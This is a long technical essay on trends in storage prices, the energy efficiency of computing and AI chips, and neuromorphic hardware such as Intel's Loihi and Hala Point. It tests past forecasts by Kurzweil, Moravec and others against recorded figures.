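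Until the early 2010s, manufacturers raised density mostly by shrinking the cells. When the smallest features reached about 15 nanometres, a cell held so few electrons that small losses, or interference from its neighbours, could change its value. Manufacturers then began to stack the cells. They deposit dozens of layers, etch deep holes through all of them at once and build a column of cells along the wall of each hole. The cells can therefore be larger. In the 40-layer chips that Fontana and his colleagues describe, the cells were 84 nanometres across and held three bits each. By 2020 Micron was shipping chips with 176 layers.

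Stacking kept flash density growing by 31% a year from 2012 to 2025, and flash passed disks in about 2014. Its price fell more slowly than its density rose. If a square inch costs the same to make each year and density grows by a fraction α, the price per bit should fall by α / (1 + α). Applied to IBM's figures for 2012 to 2025, this gives:

| | Flash | Disk | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density growth per year | 31% | 8.5% | 19% |
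| Price fall per year if area cost stayed constant | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Actual price fall per year | 17% | 13% | 14% |
| Exabytes (millions of terabytes) shipped | about 1,000 (2025) | about 1,645 (2025) | 177 (2024) |

Over those 13 years, flash density rose 34-fold, but a dollar bought only 11 times as much flash, so each square inch became about three times as expensive. Fontana and colleagues foresaw this in 2017. They thought density could rise fourfold but didn't think a fourfold fall in price was achievable. Stacking saves money as long as one round of etching serves all the layers, but manufacturers can etch a hole only so deep. Beyond about 64 layers, Fontana and colleagues expected them to build a stack in two or more tiers and repeat the expensive steps for each one.

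Each extra bit per cell also adds proportionally less capacity. Going from one bit to two doubles the capacity, while going from three to four adds a third and halves the spacing between levels, which makes errors more likely. Ethan Miller, a storage researcher whose 2026 talk Rosenthal describes, thinks flash could keep getting cheaper even after density stops growing, because manufacturers could keep using equipment they had already paid off instead of replacing it. That would lower prices for a while, but it couldn't produce steady exponential progress.

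Disk prices, by contrast, fell faster than density alone would explain. This is partly because the floods had raised prices in 2012, the starting year, but the fall from 2010 on was also about 12% a year. A likely reason is that larger drives spread the cost of one motor, case and circuit board over more platters. In *Bits per Square Inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012), Rosenthal attributed about three quarters of the earlier fall in price to density and argued that the other causes, such as growing sales and fierce competition, had all reversed. In *Storage Media Update* (2020), he granted that the industry had kept cutting the cost per byte "despite the pessimism I have repeatedly expressed".

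### Tape

Magnetic tape is much less dense than disk, but a cartridge has far more surface because it contains about a kilometre of tape. The common LTO format stored 0.9 gigabits per square inch in 2008, 4.1 in 2016 and 20 in 2025, about a hundredth of the density of disks. Because tape's bits are so large, engineers can still increase its density just by shrinking them, using methods that disks already use and, in the words of Fontana's talk, "no new physics". According to Lantz (2024), IBM has demonstrated 317 gigabits per square inch in the laboratory, 16 times the density of the 2025 product.

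Tape also costs the least, at about $2 per terabyte in 2025, excluding the tape drive. That price assumes the data can be compressed, and otherwise it would be about $5. A read can take a minute or more to start because the computer must first load the cartridge and wind the tape to the right place, so tape suits little besides archives.

### Did electronic memory replace rotating disks?

Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that electronic devices would have fully replaced rotating memory by 2019. He was nearly right about portable devices. All phones and tablets used flash by 2016, and laptops were switching to it. Kryder, by contrast, predicted in 2005 that disks would move into phones and cameras, and that the average American consumer would own 10 to 20 disks within a few years.

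Kurzweil's forecast failed in data centres. Disks still made up the vast majority of bytes shipped in 2020, and in 2025 the industry shipped 1.6 times as many bytes on disk as on flash of every kind, including the chips in phones. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) describes the end of disks as long predicted but yet to happen. Disks' share of bytes had been shrinking since 2008 but began to grow again in 2024.

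Disks have kept their market because they are cheaper than flash. Flash cost 12 times as much per terabyte as disk in 2008, 8 times as much in 2016 and between 4 and 5 times as much in 2025. If flash prices keep falling 17% a year and disk prices 13%, the two will cost the same in a little over 30 years. HAMR could delay this, and a limit on the number of flash layers could prevent it. Kurzweil was right about the direction, but he underestimated how long a cheap, slowly improving technology can keep a market where buyers care mostly about cost.

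### What cheap storage is good for

AI developers can store training data and finished models cheaply. At 2025 prices, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on about $1 of disk. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, takes 60 terabytes, or $900 of disk. Even if Kryder's law had continued, developers would have saved little compared with what they spend on processors.

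Storage is too slow for running the model. An H100 takes 0.021 seconds per token to read those weights from its memory. A fast flash drive, at about 14 gigabytes per second, takes 5 seconds, and a disk, at about 0.3 gigabytes per second, takes nearly four minutes. Disks have also become slower relative to their size. Fitting more bits along each track makes a drive read faster, but adding tracks or platters increases only its capacity, because a drive normally reads with one head at a time. Reading a 40-terabyte drive from end to end takes about 37 hours.

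This limits how far storage prices support the hardware-based forecasts. The 1.25 terabytes that Kurzweil wanted for $1,000 by 2018 cost only about $340 on disk in 2008, and Moravec's 100 terabytes cost about $1,500 in 2025, but his machine would have to read all of it in a second. Hayes wondered in 2016 whether computers still needed to keep memory and storage separate, since processors could already address 281 terabytes directly. They may not need to for a spreadsheet, but reading 100 terabytes in one second would require about 7,000 fast flash drives working in parallel.

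## How much energy does a computation take?

AI chips on sale in 2025 use about half a picojoule (half a trillionth of a joule) for each 16-bit operation at their rated speed and power. Until about 2000, the number of operations a computer could do per joule doubled roughly every year and a half. Since then it has doubled every two and a half to three years for calculations of the same kind, and about every two years on AI chips that also switched to numbers with fewer bits. Moravec and Kurzweil stated their forecasts in dollars of hardware, but whoever runs the machine must also pay for electricity and get rid of the heat.

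FLOP/s per watt is the same as operations per joule, and energy per operation is the inverse. Nvidia's H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a rated power of 700 watts, which gives

990 × 10¹² / 700 = 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule,

1 / (1.4 × 10¹²) = 0.7 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 0.7 picojoules per operation.

### Where the energy goes

A digital circuit represents a 1 by charging a wire, and the transistors attached to it, up to the supply voltage V, and a 0 by draining them. If their capacitance is C, charging them takes CV² of energy from the supply. Half of this energy turns into heat during charging, and the other half does when the circuit drains. Each change from 0 to 1 or back therefore turns ½CV² of energy into heat. Halving the capacitance halves this amount, while halving the voltage cuts it by three quarters.

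Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of wires on a chip at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, a value that hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, a typical supply today, charging and draining one millimetre of wire costs

0.2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² = 0.1 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 0.1 picojoules.

The arithmetic in a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, as much energy as moving one bit a millimetre or two. Wires already accounted for about half of the switching energy in a 2004 study that Ho and his co-authors cite. Their share has probably grown since, because transistors have shrunk while the capacitance of a millimetre of wire has stayed the same, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

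The rest is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre details to about 10% at a tenth of a micrometre. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that leakage would overtake switching power by the end of the decade. It didn't, and in 2014 researchers found that leakage made up less than 2% of the energy a processor used. During the 2010s manufacturers also adopted fin-shaped transistors, which shut off more completely. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would leak about 520 watts if they were the older flat kind and about a hundredth of a watt if they had fins.

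### The end of Dennard scaling

Under Dennard's rule, engineers shrank transistors and lowered the voltage together, which kept the heat per square millimetre constant and cut the energy of each operation. When every length and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values, the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 of its old value. With a new generation every two years, operations per joule would double every 1.3 years. If the voltage stays the same, the energy falls only to 0.7 of its old value each generation, and doubling takes 3.9 years.

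Voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s because transistors don't switch off sharply. At room temperature, a transistor's current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the voltage at which it turns on. Designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower this turn-on voltage, or the chip gets slower. Each 60 millivolts they take off the turn-on voltage multiplies the leakage by up to ten. Fins help a transistor get close to the 60-millivolt limit but can't beat it, because the limit comes from the heat of the electrons rather than the transistor's shape.

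### Koomey's law

The long-run trend in efficiency is named after Jonathan Koomey, then at Stanford University. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and every 1.52 years for personal computers alone from 1975 on.

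Energy efficiency was rising quickly long before the microchip. Among computers built with vacuum tubes, it doubled every 1.35 years as engineers made the tubes smaller and used lower currents. This fits Kurzweil's argument that a trend in computing can outlast the technology that started it. But a single line fitted to 63 years of data can hide a change in the growth rate in the last few years.

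Koomey later looked at the years after 2000 separately and found a doubling time of 2.6 years. He and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD published this in Electronic Design in 2016. Koomey writes in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that AMD's processors from 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend. The original rate gives an 83-fold gain in ten years, and the later one gives a 14-fold gain.

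Koomey attributes the slowdown in efficiency gains to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000, a few years earlier than most engineers do. His data can't settle the date, because the best and worst machines of a single year differ by a factor of two or three. Efficiency still doubled every 2.6 years, rather than every 3.9 years, as shrinking transistors alone would give at a constant voltage, so designers must have found other savings.

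Naffziger and Koomey argued that efficiency at full speed had become less important, because most computers run at full speed only 1% to 2% of the time. Better sleep modes had doubled the efficiency of AMD's laptops in typical use every 1.7 years. Sleep modes do little for chips that train neural networks day and night. The efficiency of servers at full load doubled every 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016, according to Electronic Design.

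### Why estimates for AI chips differ

A 2023 Epoch AI study by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years across 43 machine-learning chips, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 3.3 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimated a doubling time of about two years.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of arithmetic each study counted. The 2023 study used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for every chip, while the 2024 analysis ranks the most efficient chips by their 16-bit speed on tensor cores. For the same rated power, the H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its energy per operation is therefore about 0.7 picojoules for the 16-bit work and 10.6 for the 32-bit work. The 2024 analysis also covers only leading chips, which may explain some of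 the gap.

Del Sozzo and colleagues report an even faster rise for the best Nvidia GPU of each year, 55.4% a year at 16 bits. That is a doubling every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's original figure. But much of the growth, like that in their price-performance series, comes from the switch to 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores, a one-time gain that can't be repeated at 16 bits, so the match doesn't show that Koomey's law has recovered.

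| Source | Machines and period | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues | Computers of all kinds, 1946–2009 | General computing | 55% | 1.57 years |
| Electronic Design | Computers of all kinds, after 2000 | General computing | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading machine-learning chips | 16-bit, tensor cores | 40% | 2.1 years |
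| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, then 16-bit | 55% | 1.57 years |

The effect of the switch is easy to see in individual chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of when recreating AI-generated content is cheaper than storing it, gives figures for three Nvidia GPUs. The figures for the H100 and B300 follow from their rated speed and power.

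| Nvidia GPU | Year | Picojoules per 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.1 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.71 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 0.49 |

Energy per operation fell 11-fold in the four years from the P100, which has no tensor cores, to the A100. It fell another 2.9-fold over the next four years, so efficiency doubled every 2.6 years in that period. The sample is only three or four chips, but this is the same pace Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000.

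The figure for the B300 is based on the assumption that it does half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8, as is usual for Nvidia's chips. On that assumption, it is slightly less efficient at 16 bits than the B200. Its main advance is in 4-bit arithmetic, which takes about 0.08 picojoules per operation. Developers gained a great deal from the latest chips if their models tolerate 4-bit numbers, but almost nothing if they need 16 bits.

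Computing per watt has still improved faster than computing per dollar, because the power GPUs use has risen more slowly than their price. The rated power of the best Nvidia GPU rose 8.6% a year between 2007 and 2025, from 171 to 1,100 watts, while its price rose more than twice as fast.

### Rated power and measured power

The figures for AI chips all use thermal design power, the amount of heat a chip's cooling system must be able to remove. A chip can briefly draw more power than this, but on average it draws less. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) warns that such ratings often grossly overestimate actual consumption. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos considered them a reasonable approximation for AI training, because the chips run continuously. These views are compatible, since the MLPerf Power benchmark covers systems from sensors drawing a few milliwatts to training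 clusters drawing 500 kilowatts, and many of the smaller devices spend most of their time in sleep mode.

Peak speeds also overstate actual speeds, and this usually matters more. Suppose an H100 trains a model at a typical 40% of its peak speed while drawing its full 700 watts. It uses 0.71 / 0.4 = 1.8 picojoules per useful operation. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, with the rest going to other processors, networks, cooling and losses. The whole site would therefore use about 4.4 picojoules per operation, six times the figure from the data sheet. This is a slight overestimate, because in practice the chip would draw somewhat less than its rated power.

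Energy consumption is hard to measure in practice. For most machines that run trained models, the MLPerf Power rules require a certified meter and at least 60 seconds of readings. A cluster with thousands of GPUs is too big for this, so its operator combines readings from the servers' own sensors with estimates for the network switches. The results leave out separate cooling systems. They are reported in samples per joule, where a sample might be one image or one question, so they can't be converted directly into picojoules per operation.

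Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 such measurements from 60 systems. On two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2, data-centre efficiency rose more than 100-fold in about a year. Most of that gain probably came from improving software that had initially used the hardware badly, and from using numbers with fewer bits, because the gain is too large for any new chip to explain. On older tests that engineers had already optimised for, such as the image classifier ResNet, efficiency had nearly stopped improving. Companies choose whether to submit power measurements, so the results probably make the industry look more efficient than it is.

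Only 12 of the measurements are of training, but they show that training faster can take much more energy. With 64 times as many chips, companies finished training the largest Llama 2 model in 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. Uneven workloads also waste energy. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), language models cause power spikes that last microseconds, and operators keep chips below full speed to leave a safety margin. The same survey lists current accelerators at 1,000 to 1,200 watts each and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at 120 kilowatts, which is about 1,670 watts per GPU, including the rack's other components.

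### Fetching a number costs more than using it

Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, drew wide attention in 2014 to how much more energy chips spend on moving data than on arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list rough current values, which vary from chip to chip:

| Step | Picojoules per bit | Picojoules for a 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | | 0.15 |
| Send across the chip | 0.6 | 10 |
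| Send to another chip | 1–10 | 16–160 |
| Read from DRAM | 5 | 80 |

Reading a number from DRAM therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. For a language model with 70 billion one-byte weights, reading all of them once costs

70 × 10⁹ × 8 bits × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 2.8 joules.

The 140 billion operations needed to write one token use about 0.02 joules, at 0.15 picojoules each. Reading the model's weights from memory uses 2.8 joules per token if the chip serves only one user. If 100 users share each reading, it uses 0.028 joules per user, about as much as the arithmetic. Serving many users at once saves both energy and time because the chip reads the weights once for all of them.

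Chip designers can also save energy by reusing each number before fetching the next. *Hardware for Machine Learning* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison of several ways to schedule the same image-recognition network on 256 arithmetic units. The most efficient schedule kept rows of data in small memories beside the units for as long as possible. On the network's main layers, it was 1.4 to 2.5 times as energy-efficient as the alternatives, although the units did the same arithmetic. Brain-inspired chips take the use of nearby memory further by spreading it among their artificial neurons.

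### How far efficiency can still rise

Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase a bit. Before erasure the bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state, so the computer has lost some disorder. By the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that this heat is at least

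E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2, but their ranges are so wide that this hardly matters.)

An H100 uses about 250 million times the Landauer energy for a 16-bit operation. Future progress can't close most of that gap, because one operation involves thousands of transistors and each needs extra energy to prevent errors from random heat. A reliable switch probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. However, the Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer, whose every step can be run backwards, could in principle use less energy, but such circuits are very hard to build with present technology.

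Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit, for chips of the present type. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

E = Q × N + c × L × W × V².

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches per operation, c the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, L the average length of a wire, W the number of wires charged and V the voltage. They gave each quantity a range for a chip as good as this technology allows:

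| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure for switches comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips have far more circuitry per operation. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock step. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplier needs.

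Ho and his co-authors then drew random values from the ranges many times. The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, 207 times as many as the H100 performs. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years from the H100's release in 2022. At 26% a year, it takes 23.

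This limit is optimistic because it counts only the short wires around the arithmetic units and leaves out reading from memory, which already uses most of the energy when a language model serves one user. But it also assumes that chips remain digital, keep memory and arithmetic apart, lose their switching energy as heat and contain no engineered nanomaterials. A technology that breaks one of these assumptions could do better.

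Kurzweil's forecast for the mid-2040s needs such a technology. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then. Even if each of these is a 4-bit operation at the central estimate of the limit, the computer would draw

10²⁶ / (4.7 × 10¹⁵) = 2.1 × 10¹⁰ watts,

or 21 gigawatts. Kurzweil did expect carbon nanotubes or something similar to replace today's chips, but his forecast fails without a replacement, however cheap ordinary chips become.

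### The power of the largest sites

Electricity has so far cost much less than the AI chips it powers. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, while the electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But much of that $30,000 was Nvidia's profit. If competition pushed prices down towards manufacturing cost, buyers would spend about as much on power as on chips, and further falls in hardware prices would help them less.

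Power matters even more for the cheap machines in the forecasts. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would do 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. That computer would draw 7 kilowatts at the H100's 0.7 picojoules per operation and use about $6,200 of electricity a year. With the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, it would draw about 800 watts and use about $700 of electricity a year, which is still most of its purchase price.

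Developers have increased their computing much faster than chips have become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year as of 2025, and the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. If efficiency also rises 40% a year, computing at the largest site grows about 3.2-fold a year, and more than two thirds of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from using more power.

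The world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Stargate's American sites would have more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Epoch AI's researchers think power is less of an obstacle than most people believe. They have worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, though they expect companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

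## What have brain-inspired chips delivered?

On some small tasks, brain-inspired chips use tens to thousands of times less energy than conventional processors. They have not made brain-scale hardware affordable, and no leading AI system runs on them. The hope for these chips comes from the brain's low power consumption, which Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues put at about 20 watts in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*. A single Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts.

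### How a neuromorphic chip works

A resting nerve cell has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. Signals from other cells push the voltage up or down. If it rises past about −55 millivolts, the cell fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels to other nerve cells. If the signals stop too soon, the voltage drifts back to its resting value and the cell sends nothing.

Neuromorphic chips imitate this with a simple rule. At each time step, an artificial neuron updates a number V, which stands for the voltage:

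V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t),

where sᵢ is 1 if input neuron i has just fired and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that connection, and λ is slightly below 1, so that old inputs fade. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.6. Two spikes that arrive two steps apart give 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.6 = 1.09, and the neuron fires. If they arrive eight steps apart they give only 0.86, and it stays silent. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number.

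Loihi, a research chip Intel first described in 2018, has 131,072 such neurons in 128 cores. Davies, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi*, explain that each core keeps its neurons' weights in its own small memory. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message to the cores that contain the neurons it connects to. Those cores look up the weights and add them. The circuits have no central clock, so parts with no messages to process use little power. Loihi can also change its weights as it runs, based on the recent activity of the two neurons at each connection.

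Engineers expected this design to save energy in three ways. Keeping the weights beside the circuits that use them avoids fetching them from DRAM, which takes a lot of energy. A silent neuron triggers no computation, whereas a GPU normally carries out multiplications by zero like any others. And since a spike is always 1, the receiving neuron can add the weight without multiplying.

Researchers use the word "neuromorphic" loosely. *Is my Neural Network Neuromorphic?* (Bose, Acharya and Basu, 2020) found it applied to circuits that compute with continuous signals, chips that mix memory with low-precision arithmetic, and networks that communicate by spikes. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology coined the term with continuous-signal circuits in mind. Such chips have generally been small, unpredictable and hard to program. IBM's TrueNorth chip, presented in 2014, showed that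 an ordinary digital design could also run on very little power.

IBM's later NorthPole is a borderline case because it keeps memory close to its arithmetic units but runs conventional neural networks and uses no spikes. *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in Nature by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, excludes NorthPole from its record because the chip's basic units are not neurons. Bose and colleagues would probably class it as a machine-learning accelerator. In their survey of chips from 2017 to 2019, digital designs with nearby memory and low-precision numbers were about 500 times as energy-efficient as conventional processors. Chips that used continuous signals were about ten times as efficient again, but most of them were much smaller. Engineers could therefore get most of the benefit without imitating neurons.

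### The forecast of a brain on a chip

Alexey Turchin, a Russian futurist, made the optimistic case in the late 2010s. He expected chips with a million artificial neurons, such as the Akida from the company BrainChip, in the early 2020s. He assumed that they would run at hundreds of megahertz, about a million times as fast as biological neurons. A single chip would then match

1 million neurons × 1 million = 10¹² neurons

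running at the brain's speed, ten times as many as the brain has. Turchin also cited a claim that TrueNorth was 10,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips. He hoped for further gains from memristors, components whose electrical resistance can store a weight, so that one component could replace one synapse. He acknowledged that none of this proved a chip would be intelligent, but thought it justified a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

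Intel's Loihi 2 chip reached the forecast million neurons on time, in 2021, but not the forecast speed. According to Intel, Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips, runs at 20 times the speed of a human brain when it uses all its neurons. By Turchin's measure, one chip at that speed is equivalent to 20 million neurons, or a five-thousandth of a brain. A chip's circuits may switch hundreds of millions of times per second, but its neurons run more slowly because each Loihi 2 core has to update up to 8,192 of them and deliver their messages in every time step.

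Greater speed would not have made the argument sound, because a small, fast network is not equivalent to a large one. A chip with 100 million connections can store only what fits in 100 million weights, however fast it runs. To simulate a larger network piece by piece, it would have to constantly load new weights from outside, losing the advantage of keeping them nearby.

Another enthusiast had also predicted that circuits modelled on the cortex could run a million times faster than the brain. Looking back about twelve years later, the writer thought that neuromorphic chips were progressing slowly and that memristors had been overhyped, though they might still succeed. Clusters of GPUs had taken the place of brain-like hardware. The writer had originally objected to GPUs because of the memory wall, which is a real limit, but GPUs trained large networks well enough that it did not stop progress.

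### Neurons, synapses and watts

The figures for the systems below come from Intel, Davies et al., Kudithipudi et al., and The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point “Supercomputer”*. The figures for SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker2 are for their largest systems.

| System | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Use or task shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
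| BrainScaleS (Heidelberg) | 2010 design | 3.9 million | | | Simulating nerve tissue |
| SpiNNaker (Manchester) | 2013 chip | 235 million | | | Simulating nerve tissue |
| TrueNorth chip (IBM) | 2014 | 1 million | | 0.07 W | Recognising gestures |
| Loihi chip (Intel) | 2018 | 131,072 | 128 million | | Gestures, control of a robot arm |
| Pohoiki Springs (768 Loihi chips) | 2020 | 100 million | | Typically under 300 W | Searching for similar items |
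| Loihi 2 chip (Intel) | 2021 | 1 million | 123 million | | Small language model |
| Hala Point (1,152 Loihi 2 chips) | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 W | Test network fed random noise |
| SpiNNaker2 (SpiNNcloud) | By 2025 | 5.2 billion | | | Simulating nerve tissue, neural networks |

The number of neurons in Intel's largest system grew more than elevenfold in four years, doubling about every 14 months. Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with over 10 billion neurons by 2026, a tenth of the number in a human brain. Neuron count is a poor measure of progress, although its growth looks like the pace that Moravec and Kurzweil had hoped for. A neural network stores what it has learned in its connections, or synapses, so extra neurons add little without extra connections. Loihi 2 has eight times as many neurons as Loihi but slightly fewer synapses.

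Synapse counts can mislead as well. Loihi has 128 cores with 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory each, or

128 × 128 × 1,024 × 8 = 134 million bits.

The chip can fit 128 million synapses only if each weight takes about one bit. With 8-bit weights, it holds about 17 million. Loihi 2 has a similar synapse count and probably the same limit. In a later test, a network of 370 million weights ran on 32 Loihi 2 chips, or about 12 million weights per chip.

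Intel compared the number of neurons in Hala Point to the number in an owl's brain. The machine can't do what an owl does, because nobody knows how an owl's neurons are connected or what most of them compute. Kudithipudi and her co-authors agree that such comparisons overlook much of what matters about these systems, and they question whether neurons and synapses are even the right building blocks.

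### What a synaptic operation costs

A synaptic operation is the work a chip does when one spike arrives at one synapse. Hala Point can do 380 trillion of them per second and draws at most 2,600 watts:

2,600 / (380 × 10¹²) = 6.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, or about 7 picojoules each.

This figure divides one maximum by another, so it is only a rough guide, and it includes the energy for updating neurons and for the machine's 2,300 ordinary processors. An H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation at its rated speed, or 0.7 for a multiplication and an addition, which together do the work of one synapse in a conventional network. A synaptic operation on Hala Point uses about ten times as much energy. Davies and colleagues confirm that the first Loihi had the same disadvantage against typical accelerators. Loihi has to find an address and a weight for every spike, while an accelerator streams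 long rows of numbers through its circuits.

Neuromorphic chips can therefore save energy only if they do far fewer operations. Let k be the cost of a synaptic operation relative to a multiplication and addition, a the share of connections that receive a spike in one time step, and T the number of steps needed for an answer. Ignoring fixed costs, the energy used relative to a conventional chip is

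k × a × T.

With k = 10, a = 1% and T = 1, the neuromorphic chip uses a tenth as much energy as the conventional one. But many spiking networks express a number by how often a neuron fires. Distinguishing 256 levels this way takes 255 time steps, and each additional bit doubles the time. With k still at 10, a = 10% and T = 255, the neuromorphic chip uses 255 times as much energy.

Intel reports a far better figure for Hala Point on conventional networks, more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, which is about five times the H100's rated efficiency. The peak speed it reports, 20,000 trillion operations per second, is 50 times the machine's maximum rate of synaptic operations, so Intel must be counting operations that the chips skipped. The engineers had removed nine out of ten connections from the test network, and only a tenth of the neurons were active at a time, which left about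 1% of the original work. Skipping the rest is a real advantage, since an H100 can skip at most half. But the input was random noise, so the test can't show whether a network pruned this heavily would still give useful answers.

### From Hala Point to a brain

With Moravec's figure of 100 trillion synapses, a machine with as many connections as a brain would need

100 × 10¹² / (128 × 10⁹) = about 780 Hala Points,

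780 × 2,600 watts = 2 megawatts.

That is 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts, and the machine would contain about 900,000 chips. If the published synapse count assumes one-bit weights, eight-bit weights would require about eight times as many chips. The Next Platform estimated only 226 kilowatts because it matched the brain's number of neurons rather than synapses. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, while Moravec's figures for the brain give 1,000.

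At two megawatts, the 780 Hala Points could also run much faster than a brain, using every synapse about 3,000 times per second. If each synapse in the brain received one spike per second on average, the brain would do 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. At 7 picojoules each, these would take only about 700 watts. A machine running at the brain's speed would need more than that, because idle chips still use power, but perhaps much less than two megawatts. At one spike per synapse per second, the brain's 20 watts work out to 0.2 picojoules per synaptic operation.

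So the chips' energy per operation is closer to the brain's than it appears from the totals. Storage is a larger problem, because each chip holds so few weights that a brain-sized network would need hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they would sit idle most of the time.

### Where the chips beat conventional hardware

Davies and his co-authors, all at Intel, compared Loihi with processors, GPUs and other chips on tasks where it matched their accuracy. The results depended heavily on the type of network. With conventional networks that were trained and then converted to spikes, Loihi used less energy on almost every task, by up to a factor of 100. It ran small networks of this type about as fast as the other hardware did. Larger ones ran much more slowly on Loihi, because they needed more time steps and because the links between chips carried only a thirtieth as much data as those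 within a chip.

Loihi did best with networks that researchers had trained as spiking networks from the start, especially those with feedback loops. The survey often reports these results as an energy-delay product, which is the energy used multiplied by the time taken. A chip that is ten times as fast and uses a tenth of the energy has a product 100 times lower, which looks more dramatic than either saving alone. In a robot navigation test, Loihi was about as fast as a small GPU, and its energy-delay product was 83 times lower, almost entirely because it used less energy.

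The number of inputs processed at once can affect efficiency more than the choice of chip. In one test, a network read handwritten digits pixel by pixel. Loihi's energy-delay product (energy used multiplied by time taken) was 60,000 times lower than that of a GPU processing one image at a time, but only 37 times lower when the GPU processed many together. The 37-fold advantage is the relevant one for a data centre with thousands of waiting requests, but a robot or a hearing aid can't wait for inputs to accumulate, so the 60,000-fold figure is fair there.

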